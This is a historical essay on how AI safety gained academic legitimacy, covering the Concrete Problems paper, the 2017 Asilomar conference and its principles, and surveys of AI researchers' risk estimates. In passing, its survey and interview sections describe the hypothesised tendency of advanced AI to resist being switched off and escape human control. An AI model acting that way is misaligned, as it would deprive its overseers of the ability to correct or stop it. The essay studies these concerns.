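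Even with the right objective and enough feedback, the robot can do harm while it learns. *Safe exploration* means trying new methods without disastrous experiments. The robot may test different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. Habits that are harmless in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and a machine-learning system may be just as confident in the factory as it was in the office.

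Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. To study side effects, a researcher could build a simple simulated room full of vases, give a program the task of moving a block, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to. A graduate student could do this on an ordinary computer and report a numerical result. The problems MIRI worked on mostly required mathematical logic, and few machine-learning researchers had the training or inclination for them.

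The paper called all five problems "accidents", meaning cases in which people have a task in mind and the system they build for it does unexpected harm. The word was well chosen because people don't suspect engineers who study aircraft or chemical plant accidents of opposing aviation or chemistry. An accident also doesn't require a malicious machine or even a very intelligent one. The word covers both a broken vase and the loss of human control, so researchers could publish on the vase and let readers make the connection to loss of control. Amodei and colleagues set extreme scenarios aside as unnecessary to the discussion.

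*Concrete Problems* was a preprint, posted online without waiting for peer review, so its main effect on what reviewers would accept was indirect. A researcher with a new method for safe exploration could now cite a paper from Google and OpenAI to show that the problem mattered. Two years earlier, the obvious citation might have been Bostrom. The breadth of the word also had a disadvantage, because researchers in robotics and statistics had long worked on safe exploration and distributional shift for their own reasons, and a paper on either is little evidence of whether its author is worried about AI risk.

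### Polite and uninterested

David Krueger, who was starting his doctorate around this time, remembered 2016 as the beginning of a "respectful response" from other researchers. He recalled that *Concrete Problems* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy, and that open mockery became less common. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they were worried about AI, they usually said not really.

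Krueger found this bizarre. He compared it to how people politely change the subject with a cult member to avoid hearing about his beliefs. He also gave a less insulting explanation, that academics are used to colleagues doing speculative research with no clear value and see no need to object. A computer-vision researcher who thinks a friend's work on graph theory is pointless won't usually tell him so.

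Krueger's colleagues had learned to tolerate the subject but weren't persuaded of the danger. A tolerant colleague would review a paper on its merits and not warn students away from the topic, but one who was persuaded would also have to ask whether her own research was making a catastrophe more likely. The people Krueger met showed little sign of asking this. He placed the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio between these positions. By his account, Bengio had moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to thinking it valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

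Krueger was recalling these conversations about a decade later, as a campaigner on AI risk, and he may remember the frustrating ones best. But his account fits the way FLI and *Concrete Problems* had presented the subject, as a set of technical problems worth studying. Other researchers had accepted that these problems were worth studying, which was enough for a student choosing a thesis topic.

The sums and the number of papers were still small. Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, according to a guest post on AI Impacts (2017), and most of the increase came from MIRI's growth and the first involvement of industry researchers. Musk's grants, at $2 million a year, were therefore large for the field. According to the post, they led to growth in smaller technical projects in 2016. The post also reports that several important researchers had moved from charities and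 universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. These moves raised spending because the companies paid more, but may have added less to the amount of research.

Publication counts show much faster growth later. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the annual number of papers on AI safety had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The observatory's definition of safety included subjects such as algorithmic fairness, so the share concerned with loss of control must have been smaller. Its figures stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't cover how research changed once chatbots had made misbehaving AI an everyday problem for the companies that sold it.

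## January 2017: the Asilomar conference and its 23 principles

For its second conference, FLI chose Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to decide how to continue research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The AAAI panel had already used the same site in 2009. FLI also followed the biologists' example by trying to produce written rules, which it had not attempted in Puerto Rico.

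Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the biologists' meeting back to 1972. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues had proposed inserting material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects the human gut bacterium *E. coli*, and other scientists worried about the hazards. In 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Berg and ten other leading researchers signed a letter asking the field to pause high-risk experiments until it could meet to discuss them. This led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

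In February 1975, about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists spent four days at Asilomar working out how to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended containing new organisms with physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, so a biologist who ignored them could lose grants.

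Scientists admired the meeting because the people doing the research had raised the alarm themselves, stopped work and resumed it under rules they had helped to write. They also credited it with heading off stricter government regulation. Berg thought it had succeeded because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. But Sydney Brenner, who co-wrote the meeting's summary statement, later mocked the official guidelines. A reader of Slate Star Codex quoted him as saying that, by their logic, lion DNA would need stricter containment than cat DNA because lions are more dangerous to people.

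In 2000 a follow-up meeting, attended by many of the original organisers, concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had weakened scientists' claim to police themselves. Scientists kept using the Asilomar name, however. Nearly 200 experts went there in 2010 to discuss geoengineering, according to Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, and scientists invoked the 1975 meeting in Stanford University's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), a summary of talks on laboratory-grown nerve tissue. Meeting at Asilomar let AI researchers present themselves as successors to scientists who had acted before anyone forced them to. But the AI researchers had not stopped any experiments, so they had no moratorium to lift and no deadline for agreeing on specifics.

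### Who came

The conference ran from 6 to 8 January 2017, straight after a two-day workshop where winners of Musk's grants presented their work. Bart Selman said his highlight was the progress since Puerto Rico, and that he was excited to see serious technical research on safety at the workshop (Conn 2017, *Bart Selman Interview*).

Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which is far too high. The list in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, has 156 names and a question mark for one person in the group photograph whom FLI couldn't identify. It omits Demis Hassabis and Rao Kambhampati, who appear on the programme. IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, put the number at 150. The true number was probably just under 160. Blue and Hogan may have confused the participants with the people who signed the principles afterwards, who soon numbered more than 1,000.

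It was still about twice the size of the Puerto Rico meeting, and it had a wider range of opinion. Yudkowsky, Soares and several others from MIRI attended, as did Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other attendees included Google co-founder Larry Page, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

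FLI kept the order of topics that had worked in Puerto Rico. Participants discussed jobs and the economy on Friday, human-level AI on Saturday morning, superintelligence on Saturday afternoon, and law and ethics on Sunday. Scott Alexander, who attended, joked that putting superintelligence in the middle let guests tell their friends they were going to hear about Go players put out of work by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area.

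### How a 90 percent rule chooses words

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were developed. Before the conference, the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the many opinions they found about how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the people they had invited and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, proposing new principles and rewording old ones, sometimes in several competing versions. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that had at least 90 percent support.

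If 160 people took part in that last poll, any 17 of them could block a principle. Ng, Etzioni and others who agreed with them would probably have rejected a statement that superhuman AI was likely within decades, and Bostrom and the MIRI contingent would have rejected one that it was centuries away. The wordings most likely to pass were those that each side could read as something it already believed. The organisers could find them easily because they were testing several versions of the same idea.

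Principle 19, "Capability Caution", is a good example. It begins with "There being no consensus" and advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", so almost everyone could agree on it despite disagreeing about those limits.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and explained his doubts in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. As a scientist he opposed any unjustified assumptions, so "of course" he agreed with Capability Caution. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that AI would very soon have superhuman general intelligence and that people needed to worry about it. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people. The principle contains no such forecast, but Weld's concern has some basis, because it rejects only the assumption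 that progress will stop at some level and not the assumption that progress will be rapid.

Others read the same sentence differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and concluded that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable". That is a strong assumption about upper limits, though he meant it as a planning rule, not a prediction. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the principle meant people should never underestimate the power of artificial superintelligence.

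A lower threshold would have produced a different kind of document. At a 2025 summit marking the fiftieth anniversary of the biologists' meeting, participants published 27 "entreaties", each needing endorsement from only 10 percent of those present, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Under that rule, a minority can publish a demand that most participants reject, and readers can see where the experts disagree. The rule would have been a poor choice for FLI, which had set out to discover whether AI researchers had a shared vision and wanted to be able to show one.

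### Twenty-three principles in three groups

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues".

The first of the research principles sets the goal that Tegmark had read into the 2015 open letter, to create beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, told Gizmodo Australia that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial" in many ways, as long as developers thought about consequences and didn't merely make their tools faster and stronger. Other research principles are that research on beneficial AI should be funded and that competing teams should cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety.

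The ethics principles cover privacy, the sharing of wealth, autonomous weapons, human control and AI in the courts. They also include value alignment, which holds that the goals of "highly autonomous" systems should match human values. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, noticed a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He thought a machine perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology.

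The principles on AI risk come at the end of the list. Principle 21 states that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Principle 23 states that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all of humanity.

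The most alarming word in the 2015 open letter was "pitfalls". Two years later, at least 90% of a larger and more mixed gathering supported a text that included "existential risks" and "superintelligence". Researchers had become willing to use these words in public, which is some evidence that the taboo was weakening.

It is much weaker evidence that they had accepted the argument. "Expected impact" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and the principle doesn't specify a probability. Suppose one signatory thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and another thinks the chance is one in a billion. The first expects 800 million deaths on average, and the second expects eight. Both can sincerely sign principle 21, although the first must regard AI as the most urgent problem in the world and the second should be more concerned about ordinary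 accidents. Similarly, a researcher who thinks machines will never rapidly improve themselves can agree to principle 22's strict controls on self-improving AI, because he doesn't expect them to be needed.

Weld asked how he could possibly disagree with principle 21, since nobody wants to ignore the risks of a technology. But it made him uneasy because he thought it assumed a significant probability that AI threatened human existence. He thought the immediate danger depended on how much power people gave a system and how they constrained it. He pointed out that AlphaGo couldn't hurt anyone, while Knight Capital's far less intelligent trading program had lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He was also glad that some researchers were studying general AI.

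He signed because he thought the spirit of the principles was right and that it was important to get started, though he admitted to being "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and thought the list failed to separate the important ones from the rest. He also said that many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides. Counting signatures gives his the same weight as Yampolskiy's.

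### An eyewitness

Alexander thought much more highly of the conference than of its principles. He called it partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One of the best-received talks was on "breaking the taboo", and his story about the secretive postdoc and professor came from it. Eminent AI researchers, several of whom were publicly sceptical about superintelligence, watched other eminent people call for an end to the taboo and get applause, then heard about the lucrative grants on offer. This led him to remark that the conference had established common knowledge of an agreement that might not entirely exist.

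He described most of the proposed principles as platitudes, such as the idea that everybody should benefit from AI, and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. His own table's excellent moderator, a Harvard philosophy professor, calmly led the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him that people rolled their eyes or became very emotional, and his girlfriend said some tables nearly came to blows.

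If that is right, the participants disagreed more seriously than anyone could guess from a list on which every item had at least 90 percent support. Principles that upset too many people did not make the list, which probably explains both the quarrels and the platitudes. Alexander saw only one table himself, and he was a blogger who already cared about AI risk, not an AI researcher. His account is also hard to check because FLI asked participants to respect what it called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and released recordings of talks only with the speaker's approval.

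Weld's interview supports him, and so does an article in Prospect later that year. *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* reported that mixing short-term and long-term concerns at the conference had not pleased everyone, and that most traditional AI researchers were reluctant to speculate about when, or whether, human-level AI would arrive. Surveys are a better way to find out how many researchers were worried, because they don't depend on who accepts an invitation to a conference.

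Alexander mentioned another limit to the agreement. Most of the participants were American or European, and some were fairly well connected in their own governments. When the conversation turned to AI arms races, they realised they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. A principle of cooperation between rival teams is of limited use if some of the rivals did not take part in the discussion.

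### The case against the format

Blue and Hogan, who work at Canadian universities, think FLI used the 2017 meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They object that the public had no part in setting the agenda or discussing the content. They also argue that the format helped technology companies keep control of how society governs AI.

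The first charge exaggerates how much of the meeting was about extinction. Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on existential risks and "doomsday speculations", and that its sessions dealt partly with ways to circumvent regulation. But only one of the five half-day sessions was on superintelligence, and the session on law covered how to update legal systems and treaties. Still, Weld's impression was similar to Blue and Hogan's. He thought the participants had talked a lot about superhuman general AI and too little about nearer risks, such as machine-learning systems that can't explain their decisions. The formal programme may not reflect what people discussed over dinner.

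Their second charge is largely correct. FLI chose the guests, and outsiders could comment only once the list of principles was finished. Blue and Hogan also name leading critics of the AI industry who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. These four are not on Conn's list, but Meredith Whittaker, whom they also call absent, is on it and in the photograph. Kate Crawford, who had co-chaired a White House symposium on the social effects of AI with Whittaker the year before, spoke on the panel about law. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Crawford's employer as Microsoft Research. The conference therefore included some critics of AI's present-day harms, though they were few and had good jobs in the industry or universities. Nobody attended as a representative of the people such systems had already harmed, except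 perhaps Romero and Goose.

In a 2008 passage that Blue and Hogan quote, Berg wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions had to find common cause with the public early, and that once corporate scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late". AI had reached that point by 2017. Aguirre acknowledged to Gizmodo Australia that most real advances were coming from large companies such as Google, IBM and Facebook. Musk was among the conference's sponsors. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind sent at least a dozen people, nearly enough to block a principle on their own, though there is no sign that they voted together.

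The text of the principles partly supports the charge. According to principle 9, the designers and builders of advanced AI have the "responsibility and opportunity" to shape its moral implications. Under principle 3, there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Principle 16 gives "humans" the choice of what to delegate to machines but doesn't specify which humans. No principle gives voters or legislators the right to forbid a company to build a particular system. On the other hand, Lin supported early norms to keep a market focused on efficiency and profit from steering the research, and a company that wanted few restrictions would be unlikely to have volunteered for strict controls on self-improving AI.

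Aguirre wanted a very diverse set of people to take part, but he thought the process had to be grounded in the knowledge of AI developers, because they understood what the systems could do and where they were heading. The Future of Life Institute's page *Asilomar AI Principles* defends invitation-only meetings as a way for experts from industry and academia to improve common understanding. After the conference, the institute also opened a forum where it invited readers to disagree politely. The arguments for relying on experts are good when the question is what AI can do, but weaker when it is who should share in AI's profits. An AI researcher's opinion on that is worth no more than a truck driver's, and most of the 23 principles concern questions of that kind.

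### Signatures and resolutions

FLI opened the principles for anyone to sign, as it had done with the open letter. Early counts of the signatures appear in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) and Gizmodo Australia. Later counts appear in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) and a resolution reproduced on CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023).

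| Date | Signatures | AI and robotics researchers among them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2017 | over 1,500 | not given | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Early 2017 | nearly 2,300 | 880 | Gizmodo Australia |
| Probably between early 2017 and August 2018 | 3,542 | 1,200 | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2018 | more than 3,800 | not given | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2023 | 5,720 | 1,797 | CalMatters |
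| April 2026 | 5,720 | not given | Future of Life Institute |

The number of signatories did not change between June 2023 and April 2026, although the web page still invited people to sign. Either nobody new signed or FLI had stopped counting. In the same period, FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence gathered more than 100,000 signatures. The share of AI and robotics researchers among the Asilomar signatories fell from 38 percent in early 2017 to 31 percent in 2023. In 2018 FLI described the signatories as "AI researchers and experts", but by its own count most were not AI researchers.

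California's legislature was the most prominent political body to endorse the principles. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018 supporting all 23 as guiding values for AI development and for public policy. He told Techwire that advances in AI would soon shake nearly every area of policy. As reasons to support these principles, he cited the signatures of the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple and the endorsements of Musk and Hawking. Kiley could not judge the technical arguments himself, so he relied on the standing of people who could, which was the purpose of persuading experts first. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). FLI reported that the Senate vote was unanimous.

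In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, proposed a text that an Assembly analysis called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none in August, but a Senate committee did not advance it. No organisation had registered a position for or against it, which suggests that nobody expected it to help or harm them.

The analysis, as CalMatters reproduces it, also mentions the statement on extinction that leading AI researchers and executives had signed that May, and says the resolution does "not speak specifically to the existential threat". Yet the resolution quotes all 23 principles, including the one on "catastrophic or existential risks". The analyst, whose job was to explain the text to legislators, had evidently taken it for a general guide to ethical AI. That was a reasonable reading, since existential risk first appears at number 21 on the list.

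### Principles without penalties

Many other organisations published AI principles in the following years. Blue and Hogan mention the civil-society Toronto Declaration, the Montréal Declaration, and the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. They agree with FLI that the Asilomar list, one of the first, helped set the agenda for later ones. This is hard to verify from the texts alone, because almost any committee writing about AI in those years would have thought of privacy, safety and transparency anyway. The principles on self-improvement and superintelligence would be a better test of influence, since few committees would have come up with them independently.

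The principles were voluntary, and Gizmodo Australia observed that they came with no means of enforcement or revision. In 1975 the biologists had a funder willing to make their advice a condition of its grants. By 2017 the most advanced AI research took place inside companies that paid for it themselves, so no outside funder had that power over them. Lin argued that norms can work without penalties. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but he said it complied anyway for fear of global condemnation. Condemnation only works, however, if people can tell when somebody has broken the norm, and Weld thought they couldn't do so with the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons. It takes two sides to race, and each can deny that it is racing and claim that it is only making its weapons more accurate.

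In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Bill Hibbard (2017) found a similar gap within weeks of the conference. The two principles on transparency require explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He thought this was much too narrow for a technology that, according to the principles, could be a profound change in the history of life. He wanted developers to disclose what advanced systems were for and how they worked.

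When FLI called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, it quoted principle 20, under which people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. FLI described the Asilomar principles as "widely-endorsed" but complained that this level of planning was not happening.

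## 2012–2026: whether AI researchers were persuaded

By the end of 2017, AI researchers could work on safety with much less risk to their careers. Whether they believed in AI risk is a separate question. The relevant surveys measured three things that are easy to confuse: whether researchers want more safety research, how probable they think an extremely bad outcome is, and how well they know the arguments. An engineer who builds self-driving cars may want far more safety research and still think extinction is absurd. Another researcher may give extinction a 10 percent chance on a hunch, without having read Bostrom or Russell.

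Some computer scientists were worried long before anyone organised a campaign to persuade them. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible. Most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

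### From 18 percent to 5

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, before the Puerto Rico conference. They asked people to assume that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They approached 549 people, and 170 (31 percent) replied. The mean probability for the worst outcome was 18 percent.

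The groups behind that average differed widely. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average, and participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI put it at 18 percent. The average was 8 percent among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 6 percent among members of the Greek AI association. About two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, who knew Müller or Bostrom as organisers. The other two groups together averaged about 7 percent, but only 55 of their members replied.

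AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace that had won one of Musk's grants, began a longer series of surveys in 2016. It invited everyone it could reach who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, whether or not they had shown any interest in AI risk. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, about 21 percent of those invited. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5 percent. Nearly half wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

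For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. They ran the survey in autumn 2019, and 524 of 3,030 people replied (17 percent). By then 68 percent of respondents wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority. But they thought it less important than the American public did for companies and governments to manage "value alignment", which the questionnaire defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. They gave high scores to preventing bias in criminal justice and making autonomous vehicles safe. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a companion paper based on responses from 296 researchers, found them optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was about 2 percent.

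*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, surveyed language technology researchers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The survey received 480 replies, including 327 from its main target group of active researchers, or roughly 5 percent of that group. Thirty-six percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. However, the survey did not measure how likely they thought this was, and a catastrophe caused by a badly designed missile-warning system would also count.

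Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. The guesses were badly wrong on several scientific questions. For instance, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that bigger models would solve the field's practical problems. The postdoc and professor who hid their interest in AI safety from each other may have been an extreme case of this common mistake.

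### After ChatGPT

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents out of about 4,271 people contacted (17 percent). A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, extended the survey to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 respondents. In both years, AI Impacts asked about long-run outcomes and also asked more directly what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer to the direct question was 5 percent both times.

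AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10 percent.

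| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Extremely bad outcome | Want safety research to have a higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | mean 18% | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | median 5% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | median 2% (companion paper) | 68% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 480 | about 5% of main group | 36% call catastrophe plausible | not asked |
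| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | median 5% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | median 5% | 70% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | median 10% | 72% |

The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because people usually answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 percent to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, just enough to make 10 the median. The mean rose less, from 16.2 percent to 18.3.

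The answers also varied widely, from 0 to 100 percent in 2023, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares researchers' answers with those of chatbots. In December 2024 a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. But in every survey since 2019, about seven in ten researchers have agreed that safety research deserves a higher priority, which people can do without agreeing about the danger. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, was right that researchers disagree about the probabilities, but he went too far in concluding from that disagreement that the field can't agree on anything.

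Researchers who give extinction a sizeable probability can still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern.

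### Who replied, and to what question

A 10 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If ten in every hundred researchers reply and half of those give at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the survey has found about five worried people per hundred and provides no direct evidence about the ninety who didn't reply. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, 51 percent of replies would correspond to about 34 percent of everyone invited. If they are three times as likely, the true share is about 26 percent. Even a strong bias would leave a substantial minority worried, though no longer half the field.

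Grace defended the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants in order to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

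This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 2023 result. It is weaker evidence about researchers who didn't respond because they think all speculation about AI's future is a waste of time. Grace acknowledged that a few people had refused for reasons connected with their opinions, and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. Scientific American's headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, goes further than this evidence allows, since some of the known biases lowered the survey's risk estimates. For example, people whose first degree was from Asia were less likely to reply but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

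The surveys may also miss the people who mattered most to the expert route. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had published less influential work than nonrespondents and were more likely to be academics. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The survey can't show whether those researchers are more or less worried than academics.

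The wording of questions matters too. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, and others about the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 5 percent to the general question and 10 percent to the specific one. The second probability should not be higher, because any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably came from the wording. Perhaps naming a particular cause made the danger easier to imagine.

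Forecasts of AI's arrival have the same problem. In 2023 researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly seventy years.

A harder problem is that respondents may not mean "5 percent" literally. Grace mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replied that somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that the result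 had appeared only once. This is fair, but it doesn't show which form of the question gives better answers.

Disempowerment differs from extinction, and some surveys define disaster much more broadly than either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. Financial losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. A large cyberattack could cause such losses without anyone losing control of an AI system.

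### What researchers knew of the argument

Grace found that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, while those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This protects the surveys from one criticism, but it makes it harder to credit the expert route with persuading researchers. If people who can't remember considering the question give the same median as everyone else, that median is no sign that the argument persuaded them.

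Severin Field examined experts' familiarity with ideas about AI risk more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of the 111 AI experts he surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the name for Omohundro's idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents divided roughly into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent, a division that resembles Karnofsky's dispute with Yudkowsky in 2012.

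The least concerned people in Field's survey were the least familiar with ideas about AI risk. He took this as a reason to explain the basics better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the correlation doesn't prove that reading made them worry. The survey had only 111 respondents, so its percentages are a rough guide to the field.

Interviews show more directly how researchers respond to the argument. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at the main machine-learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected very advanced AI, then presented the problem of giving it the right goals and the argument that it might resist being switched off. The researchers were split over both. Some said that engineers would test a system before using it, or that people would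 monitor it. Others said that alignment need not be perfect, since humans don't share one another's goals either.

When Gates's team contacted the participants again months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and far fewer said they had done something new at work as a result. This suggests that a patient, hour-long conversation with an interested researcher could make some difference. But the participants were judging their own change of mind, and the study had no comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else.

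Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read and rate essays and talks on AI risk for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). The researchers tended to prefer technical material written for people like themselves, especially by other machine-learning researchers, and to dislike philosophical and speculative writing. Their favourites included a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and an essay by Sam Bowman urging fellow language researchers to take the subject seriously.

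These results support the expert route's assumption that it matters who makes the argument, though a reputation in the reader's own subfield apparently helped more than one in AI generally. That fits Krueger's memory of deep-learning researchers dismissing Russell. But Steinhardt's posts also differ from a philosopher's in style and content. To separate the author's influence from the essay's, Gates and Burns would have had to put different names on the same essay.

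### Why the conferences can't be isolated

Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2019 and by only four in the next five years. The large rise came well before ChatGPT, in the years of *Concrete Problems*, Asilomar and the work paid for by Musk's grants. Researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome went from 5 percent in 2016 to about 2 percent in 2019 and back to 5 percent in 2022. If the campaign to win over experts caused these changes, it increased their support for safety research without convincing them that extinction was more likely.

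The effort to build academic respectability may not have caused the rise in researchers' support for safety research. Between 2016 and 2019, newspapers also reported on biased algorithms and a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, and either could make a researcher favour safety research. AI Impacts' definition of safety research covered any research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, including work to make today's systems easier to understand.

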